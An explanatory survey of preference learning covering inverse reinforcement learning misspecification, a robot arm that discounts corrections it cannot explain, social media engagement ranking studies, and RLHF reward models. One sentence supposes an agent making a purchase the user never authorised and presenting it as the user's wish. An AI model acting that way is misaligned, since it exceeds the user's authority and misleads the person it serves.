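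A more general assumption is that people use their limited time and attention sensibly. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, think this may be enough to avoid the problem. On this view, a habit can be reasonable because it saves planning, whereas working out the best option and then taking the worst saves nothing. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered the idea and thought it extremely difficult to put into practice.

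A system could also study mistakes where the person's aim is already known, a method that *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) discusses. In a game that everyone is trying to win, for example, a losing move is an error. The system then has to assume that people make similar errors elsewhere.

Knowing how someone reached a decision might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a strong hand who calls her opponent's bet. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. The call fits both explanations, but the calculations behind it would differ. To use such evidence from a human brain, an observer would have to know what its internal signals mean.

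*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) shows that an observer can sometimes recover people's preferences exactly even when they do not decide optimally. It considers people who, much like LookOut, make yes-or-no decisions without knowing all the facts. Their preference is a trade-off between two kinds of mistake. Cautious and bold people decide alike in clear-cut cases, so the borderline cases reveal the trade-off. The paper also shows that greater uncertainty makes the preference easier to identify.

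### When the assumptions are slightly wrong

No model of human error will be exactly right, and some small inaccuracies matter much more than others. According to Skalse and Abate's 2022 paper, an algorithm that assumes perfect choices tolerates no departure from them. The noisy-choice model tolerates a wrong β, because the inferred reward function still ranks every policy correctly. If the system only needs to find the best policy, the person only has to take the best action in each situation more often than any other. Tom fails to meet even this condition if his friends are right, because he nearly always takes the worse breakfast on workdays.

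An error in γ, the discount for delay, can distort the inferred reward function far more. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that any such error, however small, can leave the inferred and true reward functions about half the maximum distance apart, which makes them nearly unrelated.

For example, a reward function might give Tom 90 points for entering a café and take away 100 when he leaves one step later. If γ is 0.9, the later loss counts as 90 points when he enters, so the two cancel and have no effect on what he does. If γ is really 0.91, he loses 1 point on each visit. Amounts 1,000 times larger would also cancel at 0.9, so a system that assumes 0.9 cannot rule them out, but at 0.91 he would lose 1,000 points on each visit, which could outweigh everything else he wants.

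A system could avoid such cases by excluding strange reward functions in advance, provided it does not exclude the true one. More accurate models of behaviour may also help. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites an experimental study in which wrong models caused large errors in the inferred reward, and the errors shrank as the models became more accurate. Skalse and Abate do not expect any model to be free of error outside very narrow tasks.

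### A rule that sometimes gives no answer

Economists face a similar problem when they judge whether a policy makes people better off and those people's choices conflict. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, do not try to work out what the person really wants. Under their rule, option x is better than option y only if the person never chooses y when x is available:

$$x\,P^{*}\,y \iff y \notin C(X,d) \text{ for every } (X,d) \in G \text{ with } x, y \in X$$

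X is the set of options and d is the framing, such as the order of the options or which one is the default. C(X, d) contains the options the person would be willing to choose, and G is the collection of choice situations the economist counts as relevant.

Suppose Tom orders porridge when he chooses the evening before, but takes the croissant when he chooses at the bakery. The rule ranks neither above the other. If he never takes a stale roll when either is available, both rank above the roll. An assistant following the rule could exclude the roll, but would have to ask Tom about the other two or use a default. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of someone who takes strawberry jam when only one other flavour is available, but takes nothing when there are thirty. Here too, the rule ranks neither option above the other. The rule can never rank A above B, B above C and C above A, so any finite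 set of options includes at least one that has no other ranked above it.

The rule avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem because it uses choices directly, without treating them as evidence of underlying preferences. However, each additional situation can only remove conclusions, and Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that the rule might be almost useless if every conceivable situation counted. They therefore let the economist exclude some, such as those that confuse or manipulate people. Deciding whether to count Tom's evening choice or his choice at the bakery again requires a judgement about human error, and they accept that choices alone cannot settle it. The rule also treats any mistake a person makes consistently as the better option for them. Evans and colleagues mention someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. If he chooses to smoke in every situation that counts, the rule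 ranks smoking as better for him.

### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should not aim to satisfy a person's preferences even if it can infer them. In their view, people construct preferences from reasons and values, and a ranking leaves out the reasons. A system that knows Tom ranks porridge above croissants, but not that he is worried about his heart, has little basis for predicting what he would want from an unfamiliar menu.

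Some options may also be impossible to rank. One example is a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to one that offers material security but no political freedom. A person may find neither option better without finding them equally good, and a reward function that gives each a single number cannot represent this. Preferences also change, sometimes because people adapt to bad circumstances, and it is then unclear whether the earlier or the later ones should count. It is also unclear which should count when people's clicks conflict with what they say they want. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people form some preferences while using a system, so a system could satisfy people by changing what they want.

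Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead hold an assistant to the standards of its role, which the people affected would have to negotiate. They suggest that it should not apply a preference from one context to another without good reason, or pretend to know the answer to a hard choice. They accept reward functions for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people are usually willing to trade quality against cost, and agree that an assistant would still have to learn each user's preferences. Tom's assistant would still need assumptions about his mistakes to infer from his breakfasts what he wants, but the standards of its role would determine whether it could act on its conclusion or had to ask him first.

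## A robot arm that learns less from corrections it cannot explain

Tom's breakfasts fitted four explanations equally well, but it can also happen that none of the explanations a system considers fits what a person does. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a household robot arm carrying a cup. Its owner wants the cup kept close to the table, so she pushes the arm down. The robot's list of things a person might care about does not include distance to the table.

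A standard learning method assumes that one of the listed objectives is correct and favours whichever best explains the push. If pushing the arm down happens to move the cup away from a laptop, the robot will infer that she is worried about the laptop. Keeping track of uncertainty does not prevent this, because a robot that gives 60% probability to one listed objective and 40% to another still gives none to what she wants.

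Bobu and colleagues want the robot to detect that it cannot explain the push and to learn less from it. They use β, the number in the noisy-choice model that measures how reliably people choose what they value. Engineers usually fix β in advance, but this robot infers it together with the objective. Someone pursuing a listed objective should look fairly reliable under that objective. If she seems to push at random under every listed objective, the list is probably incomplete. The team calls the inferred β the robot's situational confidence.

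### Inferring the objective and β together

The method works with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed, so the noisy-choice model makes the probability of a push proportional to exp(−β × cost). The robot holds a belief b about every combination of objective θ and β, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each push u:

$$b'(\theta,\beta)\;\propto\;P(u \mid \theta,\beta)\,b(\theta,\beta)$$

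The symbol ∝ means that the robot rescales the results to add up to 1. Doubling every cost and halving β would leave the predictions unchanged, so the team fixes the overall size of the weights in each objective. Otherwise, values of β could not be compared across objectives.

Suppose the robot considers only two objectives, keeping the cup away from the laptop and taking the shortest path. The owner can push the arm away from the laptop, along the shortest path, or down towards the table. The laptop objective assigns a penalty of 0 to the push away from the laptop and 1 to the other two. The path objective assigns 0 to the push along the shortest path and 1 to the other two. The robot starts by treating the two objectives as equally likely, and β = 0 and β = 5 as equally likely.

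She pushes down, which is costly under both objectives. If β is 0, she pushes at random and the probability of this push is 1/3. If β is 5, the probability under either objective is

$$\frac{e^{-5}}{1+2e^{-5}}\approx 0.0066$$

The probability that β = 0 therefore rises from 0.5 to (1/3) / (1/3 + 0.0066), or about 0.98. The probability of each objective stays at 0.5, because the push was equally unlikely under both.

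A robot with β fixed at 5 would also stay at 50% here, but only because of the tie. The difference appears when the downward push also moves the cup away from the laptop, which lowers its cost under the laptop objective:

| Her push | Cost under the laptop objective | Belief in the laptop objective, β fixed at 5 | The same belief, β inferred | Belief that β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 1 | 50% | 50% | 98% |
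| Down and slightly away from the laptop | 0.8 | 73% | 51% | 96% |
| Down and well away from the laptop | 0.1 | 98% | 68% | 64% |
| Away from the laptop | 0 | 99% | 80% | 40% |

After three pushes like the one in the second row, the robot with a fixed β assigns a 95% probability to her caring about the laptop, while the robot that infers β is still at 50%. Inferring β gives much weaker protection in the third row, where a wrong objective explains the push fairly well. The last row shows a drawback of inferring β, which is that the robot also learns more slowly from a push it can explain.

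How the robot should respond to a low β depends on the setting. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot raise a flag when the most probable β is below a threshold under every objective. If the robot is carrying something with a person, it could then stop and ask what she wants. If it is doing its own task near her, it could ignore the push and continue as planned.

### Reducing the update in real time

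The full calculation is too slow for an arm that must respond while someone is pushing it. The team therefore estimates β from wasted effort. The robot works out the smallest push u\* that would have changed the listed features of its path, such as the distance to the laptop, by the same amount as the actual push u. It then calculates

$$\hat\beta=\frac{k}{2\lambda\,(\lVert u\rVert^2-\lVert u^{*}\rVert^2)}$$

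k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is the model's weight on the person's effort. If nearly all her force went into changing a listed feature, the denominator is small and the estimate is high. If she pushed hard in a direction that barely changed the listed features, the estimate is low, because someone who wanted only those changes could have made them with less effort.

The robot then adjusts the weights θ of its objective:

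$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta-\alpha\,w\,(\Phi_{\text{pushed}}-\Phi_{\text{planned}})$$

Φ stands for the features of a path, and α sets the size of the step. w is the robot's estimate of the probability that its list can explain the push. Standard methods in effect set w to 1. When w is 0, the robot keeps its old weights, so a push to hold the cup upright doesn't change how far the robot stays from the laptop, but it also doesn't teach the robot to hold the cup upright.

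### Studies with people

The team first tested the full calculation on demonstrations, in which people guide the arm through the whole task. Twelve people moved a seven-jointed arm holding a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf, across a laptop, to just above a table. The robot considered nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100, and 19 objectives that gave different weights to efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop. A sample of 1,500 computed paths represented everything the person could have done instead.

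| What people had to do | On the robot's list? | Result from single demonstrations | Result from all 12 together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | Correct objective and high β in 10 of 12 | Correct objective, lower β |
| Keep the cup away from their body | No | No objective favoured, low β | The same, more strongly |
| The same, from another starting position | No | For some, the laptop objective with high β | Low β, laptop objective slightly favoured |
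| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear winner | Correct objective, fairly high β |

The test failed in the last two rows. From the new starting position, some people who steered the cup away from their bodies also steered it clear of the laptop, and the robot confidently drew the wrong conclusion. In the table task, the robot's formula added up the distance to the table at every point, so the best path dropped straight to the tabletop and then slid along it. Most people lowered the cup gradually. They were pursuing a listed objective, but the robot's formula defined "close to the table" differently than they did.

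For corrections, 12 other people each pushed the arm once while it followed a fixed path. The team then changed which features were on the robot's list and estimated β again from the same recordings, so the same push could be explained under one list and unexplained under another. Estimates of β were significantly higher for explained pushes (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017) and close to zero for unexplained ones. Unexplained pushes still changed the listed features noticeably, so a standard method learns the wrong thing from them.

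Another 12 people, aged 18 to 30 and mostly with technical backgrounds, then corrected a robot that learned as they pushed it. The robot either carried a cup too high above the table or held it at the wrong angle. In half the tasks, the relevant feature was on its list. Each participant tried one version with a fixed β and one that estimated it, in random order and without knowing how either worked. The team showed participants the path to aim for so that they all taught the same preference.

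When the feature was missing from the list, the version that estimated β ended up significantly closer to the desired path (p = 0.001), and its weights fluctuated less during learning (p = 0.0025). When the feature was on the list, the two versions did not differ significantly on either measure. The study had only 12 participants, so this result does not rule out a small loss of learning speed like the one in the worked example.

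In a survey, participants reported less unintended learning from the version that estimated β. The paper reports p = 0.0046 for this difference, but the degrees of freedom it lists would give about 0.02. Participants did not rate that version significantly higher for completing the task or understanding what they wanted, which is unsurprising because a robot that ignores a push to straighten the cup keeps holding it at an angle.

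The team had set up the estimator using the earlier recordings, in which people also corrected height and angle on the same arm. The study therefore does not show how well the estimator would recognise a new kind of concern.

### Where the test fails

Bobu and colleagues consider the biggest limitation of their method to be that a wrong objective can explain a person's input fairly well. The robot then treats the remaining mismatch as a small error by the person. This becomes more likely as the list of possible objectives grows, because a robot with thousands of them will usually find one that roughly fits a single push. Only many varied inputs can expose the mistake, since each may fit some objective even though no objective fits them all. If the list contained every combination of wants and planner, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, the test would never detect a problem.

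The method also cannot determine whether the robot's list is missing an objective or its model of the person is bad. Someone with a tremor may want exactly what the list describes and still push the arm in ways that look random. A better model of her movements would help her, but adding objectives to the list would not. Learning less is a reasonable stopgap in both cases until the problem can be identified.

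Someone who changes her mind could cause similar confusion. If she first steers the cup away from the laptop and later stops caring about the laptop, no single objective explains both demonstrations, and the robot may infer a low β even though both of her wishes were on its list. The team left changes of mind to later work, along with tasks more complicated than moving a cup with a handful of features.

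Later robots also learn what they were missing. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), when β falls below a threshold, the robot stops updating its objective and has the person teach it the missing feature. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to robots that help a person steer. If no known goal explains the person's steering, the robot gives back full control, watches what the person does and adds the new goal to its list. In the paper's user study, this outperformed earlier methods when the robot did not know the person's goal.

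Bobu's more recent work mostly concerns features that are on the list but people have taught badly. The robot in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) detects these features, names them in plain language and asks for new demonstrations. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), it instead shows the person two movements that differ in the neglected feature and asks which is better. In simulation, this beat standard question selection by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. The robot still needs a list of candidate features, so if the table were missing from that list, the method would not discover that the owner in the first example cares about it.

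### Little of this has reached language-model assistants

Researchers have applied very little of this test to assistants built on language models. Some training methods vary β, but in them a low value represents a fault in the person giving feedback. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to judge whether a known bias, such as anchoring on the first number seen, probably affected someone's choice between two answers. If so, the method lowers β for that choice, and the reward model learns less from it. This resembles the robot's reduced update, but the method responds to a suspected bias and never checks whether every available account of the person's preferences fails to explain the choice.

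Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, estimate the reward model and people's reliability together, which is closer to the robot's joint inference. Their method lets reliability vary with characteristics such as age but uses the same reward model for everyone. A group that cares about something the reward model leaves out could therefore look careless or even hostile, which is the confusion Bobu and colleagues warned about. A developer using the method could then discount the group's choices because the model failed to represent its preferences.

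Assistants that keep several guesses about a user usually compare them only with each other. *HyperTrace* (Shen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) keeps five descriptions of what a user wants and raises the weight of those that best predict the user's choices. Because the weights always add up to 1, two descriptions that gave the user's choice probabilities of 2% and 1% would end up with the same relative weights as two that gave it 80% and 40%. The system can rewrite or replace a description at each turn, but the weights do not show when all five are poor.

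The system does have a filter that skips greetings, typos and other turns with no useful evidence, which made up 49% of turns in a test on 50 people's conversations. With GPT-5 doing the inference, the system correctly predicted which answer a user would choose 61% of the time with the filter and 51% without it, so learning nothing from some inputs helps. However, the filter removes turns that reveal little about preferences, whereas the robot's test is meant for a deliberate push that reveals a great deal about them.

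Other assistants can add to their lists. The system in *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) interviews investors about their preferences and can propose a new dimension when someone mentions a concern that matches nothing in its model. This is a direct way to find a missing preference, as long as the person mentions it and it can be measured from the data on the investments. The team tested the system only on simulated investors.

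Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, had a language model propose new goals during a conversation and then compare them in pairs. In a test of 30 multiple-choice questions, their ranking method was always right when the list of options was guaranteed to include the correct answer. When a model had to generate the list itself, accuracy fell to 33%. GPT-5.4-mini, asked directly for the most likely goal, fell from 59% to 32%, so better ranking helped little when the right goal might be missing from the list.

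Their method includes something like the robot's test. If two goals seem equally unlikely, both lose the comparison, and the assistant can keep discussing goals that score too low with the user. But a bad goal still gains points whenever the model rates it as more likely than a worse one, so it can pass if the other goals on the list are worse.

An assistant that has more information about a user may still fail to recognise what it is missing. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of assistants that operate a phone, a longer user history improved the inferences and reduced needless questions, but it barely helped with preferences that the assistant could learn only by asking. Telling the assistant to look for unresolved points before starting led it to ask more questions, both necessary and unnecessary. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that frontier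 models also systematically fail to recognise when a user's stated preferences do not settle what to do. An agent built on such a model might make a purchase that the user never authorised and present it as what the user wanted.

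## Twitter's feed: engagement taken as a preference

Bobu and colleagues' robot learns less from a push that fits none of the objectives on its list. Most large social media feeds instead treat almost anything a person does with a post as a sign that they want more posts like it. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes how Twitter, now X, ranked posts in April 2023. For each post, Twitter predicted how likely the user was to engage in each of ten ways, such as reposting it, replying to it or staying on it for at least two minutes.

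A ranking of this kind adds the predictions up:

$$\text{score}(x)=\sum_k w_k\,P(k\mid u,x)$$

P(k | u, x) is the probability that user u will engage with post x in way k, and w_k is the weight the company gives to that kind of engagement. Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10. A user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1% chance of replying to it, so the photo scores 0.2. She has a 3% chance of liking a rant about a politician and a 4% chance of replying, so the rant scores 0.43 and appears first. The score is the same whether she would reply to agree or to complain.

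Real rankings often contain hundreds of further terms, including scores for the quality of a post, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024). But the basic method is still in use. X published new ranking code in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. X describes a model based on Grok that predicts the probability of each kind of engagement and combines the results in a weighted score.

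The method relies on revealed preference. The user stopped at the rant when she could have scrolled past it, so the feed infers that she wants more posts like it. However, people stop for posts that infuriate them as well as for posts they enjoy, and that inference is right only if they want more of both.

### What 806 users saw, and what they said they wanted

Milli and colleagues tested this inference by asking users about the posts in their own feeds. Over two weeks in February 2023, they recruited 806 US adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension collected the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, while hiding them from view. At the same moment, the team collected the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. Participants then reviewed all of these posts in random order. For each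 one, they rated the emotions the author expressed and the emotions they felt themselves, and said whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter. For political posts, they also rated the post's leaning, its hostility towards their political opponents, and how it made them feel about each side.

The table gives the average difference between the two feeds in standard deviations, which measure how much posts in the chronological feed varied.

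| Measure | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anxiety expressed by the author | +0.23 |
| Sadness expressed by the author | +0.22 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
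| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants posts like it, all posts | +0.06 |
| Reader wants posts like it, political posts only | −0.18 |

Readers reported more of all four emotions in the survey with the ranked feed: happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety. The team had expected it to leave them happier and less angry, since companies test whether people come back. Among political posts, the difference in expressed anger rose to 0.75. The pattern was similar when GPT-4, rather than the readers, labelled the posts.

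The last two rows compare the ranking with stated preferences. Overall, the ranked feed did slightly better than the chronological one, so engagement carries some information about what people want. But the ranked feed did worse for political posts. If users had wanted angrier politics than the accounts they followed were supplying, they would have rated the ranked political posts higher than the chronological ones.

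The audit covers one platform at one point in time, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey. They also had to consider every post, including those they would normally have skipped. The ranked feed differed in more than its order, because Twitter added posts from accounts the user did not follow.

*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the data by account, using 188 left-leaning participants matched with 188 right-leaning ones. Elon Musk, who owned Twitter, appeared in 94 of their chronological feeds and 179 of their ranked ones. Right-leaning accounts gained visibility in the ranked feed, but this advantage disappeared once the team controlled for how agitating an account's posts were, whether it was verified and whether Musk had replied to it or reposted it. These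 are correlations, so Musk may have appeared more often in ranked feeds because users engaged heavily with him, or because the ranking favoured him for other reasons.

### A feed built from the answers

Milli and colleagues also used the survey to build a third feed. They scored each post 1 if the participant wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, then kept the ten highest-scoring of the twenty or so posts they had collected, breaking ties at random. Compared with Twitter's ranking, this feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and hostile.

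Most of the reduction in partisanship and hostility came from showing fewer posts by the reader's political opponents. The feed contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards opponents. Ranking by stated preferences could therefore reinforce what people already believe. Milli and colleagues contrast this with research on Facebook, where ranking by stated preferences reduced the share of posts from users' own racial or religious group. People may favour their own political side deliberately, in which case more reflection would not remove the preference.

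This part of the study was exploratory and limited by its small pool of posts. Twitter's engagement ranking had already chosen about half of the posts, so there may have been few civil ones from opponents to pick. In a variant, the team broke ties in favour of posts without hostility towards opponents. This greatly reduced such hostility without increasing the share of posts from the reader's own side, but the researchers chose the rule themselves rather than deriving it from users' answers.

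### When more engagement means less value

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) bases a model of social media on the example of a party guest who has almost emptied a bowl of crisps. If the host refills it, the guest may be delighted, or she may have been hoping that somebody would take it away. The user in the model has an impulsive side, which reacts to the post in front of her, and a reflective side, which thinks ahead. If a post hooks the impulsive side, she goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Otherwise the reflective side decides whether she continues, and it also decides whether she opens the app at all.

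Let v be the average value of a post to her reflective side while she is still interested, and W the value of whatever else she could do in the time it takes. After each post, she remains interested with probability q. Each post hooks her impulsive side with probability p. On average she views 1/(1 − q) posts before losing interest, then another p/(1 − p) because she can't stop. Her expected session length T and net value S are

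$$E[T]=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}$$

$$E[S]=\frac{v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}$$

If the second expression is negative, she stays away and both are zero. With v = 2 and W = 1, the model gives:

| Feed | Posts viewed | Net value to her |
|---|---|---|
| No post hooks her (p = 0, q = 0.8) | 5 | 5 |
| Three posts in four hook her (p = 0.75, q = 0.8) | 8 | 2 |
| No post hooks her, but she stays interested longer (p = 0, q = 0.875) | 8 | 8 |
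| Nine posts in ten hook her (p = 0.9, q = 0.8) | 0 | 0 |

A company that measures only session length cannot tell the second feed from the third. If it keeps increasing p, sessions lengthen to ten posts, at which point she gets no net value from them and any further increase makes her quit.

Posts that hook people can also be better. Suppose v rises with p, so that v = 2 + 0.8p. Her net value then peaks at 6 when p is 0.5 and she views six posts. Session length keeps growing until p is about 0.9, when she views between 13 and 14 posts and gets no net value. Engagement is therefore a good guide to her net value only until p reaches 0.5.

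The company in this model wants only to make its users happy, so removing the profit motive would not correct its mistake. But Kleinberg and colleagues have to assume that the reflective side's preferences are the real ones. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that normative assumptions of this kind are unavoidable, but someone who thinks an evening of idle scrolling is well spent might reject this one.

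### What it means when people come back

In the model, the reflective side decides whether to open the app, so returning is better evidence of value than a long session. *Ranking by engagement* (2023) describes long-run retention as companies' main goal, for which they would generally sacrifice a substantial amount of engagement. People who have worked at and studied large platforms argue in Lawfare that focusing on engagement alone misdescribes both the companies' motives and their systems.

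By this measure, ranked feeds do well. Cunningham and colleagues report that when several platforms kept some users on a roughly chronological feed for long periods, those users spent less time on the platform and were less likely to keep using it. In 2020 experiments, a chronological feed reduced time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Twitter users in a chronological group that began in 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day. These comparisons test whole ranking systems, including quality filters, so they do not isolate the effect of predicting engagement.

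A user's return also shows only that visiting is worth more to her than staying away. In the second row of the table, she returns for a net value of 2, although another feed would have given her 5. If she opens the app out of habit, her return shows even less.

Most companies test a change to the feed for only a few days or weeks, so they could miss a slow loss of interest. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 specialists from 15 platforms and four universities, who mostly agreed that short-run and long-run effects rarely point in opposite directions. In 95% of 200 Netflix tests, the company would have made the same decision after two weeks as after two months. Content quality was one of the exceptions. When Facebook removed some quality terms, including those against clickbait, from its ranking for a random group of users, the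 group was more active after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but up after three months. These reversals look like the crisps problem, although neither company measured how much value users got.

### Errors in what people say

Survey answers also need interpretation. Participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop had found that users answered significantly differently when asked whether a post angered them than when asked whether it would anger other people. Asking whether a post was "worth your time" sets such a low bar that most people choose one of the top two ratings. A company can also try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers support a decision it already wants to make. Since few users see a survey, the company must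 predict everyone else's answers. One platform reported a typical correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers.

Stated preferences can also be aspirational. A user may ask for long articles about climate policy because she wants to be someone who reads them, then scroll past every one. Milli and colleagues did not test whether people would use or enjoy the feed built from their answers.

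Some survey questions predict later behaviour better than others. *Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta, surveyed tens of thousands of people about a video they had just been shown. A model that used only behaviour and background data correctly predicted whether someone would return the next day 78% of the time. Adding people's answers about how likely they were to return for similar posts raised this to 83%. Asking whether the video was worth their time, or matched their interests, made no significant difference. But in answering the most predictive question, people were forecasting their own behaviour, so their answers may do little to reveal a wish to use the app less.

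Companies can also use surveys to correct what they infer from engagement. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) compares the company's earlier rules for inferring interests with what users said. When those rules identified a video as a match for someone's interests, they were right 48.3% of the time. A model trained on survey answers raised this to 63.2%. In a test with more than 10 million users, adding the model's predictions to the ranking raised the number of high survey ratings by 5.4% and total engagement by 5.2%. Taking stated preferences into account can therefore also increase engagement, and a ranking that relies on engagement alone may not maximise it.

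### Feeds ranked by something else

Outside researchers have used browser extensions to re-rank people's real feeds without the platform's cooperation. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) describes a ten-day experiment with 1,256 X users before the 2024 US election. A language model identified posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. For one group, the extension moved these posts far down the feed. Compared with a control group, these users felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and reported less anger and sadness while scrolling. A group that saw more such posts felt 2.5 degrees colder than its own control group. The team found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts, though a larger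 study might have detected small changes.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on X, Facebook and Reddit for six months, with 9,386 people. Some moved constructive posts up, while others added news from credible sources or political posts likely to interest both parties. Together they narrowed the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other by about 1.5 degrees. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, so X's own ranking was not maximising the time these users spent there.

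Users also reported slightly worse experiences under the new rankings, by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of the decline came from the ranking that added news and another that challenged political stereotypes. Both added posts from unfamiliar accounts, which may have displaced posts that people valued. The researchers decided what the feed should promote in these experiments, and a feed can achieve a social goal without giving users what they say they want.

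### Is a chronological feed neutral?

A chronological feed relies on a stated preference, the list of accounts the user has chosen to follow, and does not use her clicks to infer what she wants. This makes it an obvious default and a candidate for the option without profiling that European law requires the largest platforms to offer. But it gives more space to accounts that post often, and what the user sees depends on when she looks.

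A chronological feed also leaves out filters that many users might want. Cunningham and colleagues report that when researchers moved users to a chronological feed in 2020, Facebook users saw 70% more content from untrustworthy sources and Instagram users saw 20% more. Chronological order doesn't necessarily expose people to more varied politics, either. In Efstratiou and colleagues' data, participants with the same political leaning had more accounts in common in their chronological feeds than in their ranked ones.

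The ranking partly determines which accounts people follow. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 X users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one increased engagement and moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. It also led them to follow more conservative activists. If they had gone back to the chronological feed, they would have seen 60% more posts from conservative accounts than people who had never switched.

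Turning the ranking off had no comparable effect. People who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one kept following the same kinds of accounts, and their political views did not change significantly. The two groups had chosen different feeds before the experiment, so they may also have differed in ways the team could not measure. Still, the result suggests that the ranking continues to influence a user after she switches to the chronological feed. Milli and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their audit, where the ranking's earlier influence on whom people followed could have made the two feeds look more alike than they otherwise would have.

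Few people switch to the chronological feed. In Gauthier and colleagues' sample of active users, 76% were on the ranked feed, but that was X's default, so it is only weak evidence that they preferred it. A new user who follows nobody has nothing to read in the chronological feed, and the ranking has none of her clicks to learn from.

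## Learning one user's preferences when there is little or no history

A chatbot has to answer a new user's first question without any record of her. If she asks how a mortgage works, she might want three sentences or a full page. The length of the answer depends largely on a reward model, which the developer trained on other people's choices between answers.

### How comparisons become scores

To train a reward model, a developer shows people two answers to the same request and records which one each person prefers. The model gives every answer a score r. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the scores of answers a and b into the probability that a person prefers a:

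$$P(a \succ b)=\frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)}+e^{r(b)}}$$

This is the noisy-choice model with two options and β set to 1, so only the gap between the scores matters. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the original model. Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

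Suppose 60% of people firmly prefer brief answers and 40% firmly prefer detailed ones. The model fits their choices best when it predicts a 0.6 probability that the brief answer is chosen, which requires scoring that answer ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher than the detailed one. A chatbot that maximises the score then gives everyone brief answers and disappoints 40% of them. The model would learn the same gap if everyone leaned slightly towards brevity and chose the brief answer six times in ten, but brief answers would then suit everyone fairly well. Collecting more comparisons does not help distinguish these cases, because the model has no information about which choices came from the same person.

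### What the reward model never sees

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, gave this problem a general form. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the person is, what day it is or which instructions the person followed. They prove that with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the reward model ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count:

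$$BC(a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

𝒜 is the set of possible answers, and p(a, b) is the fraction of the time that a is chosen over b. An answer ranks highly if it is chosen in a large share of its comparisons.

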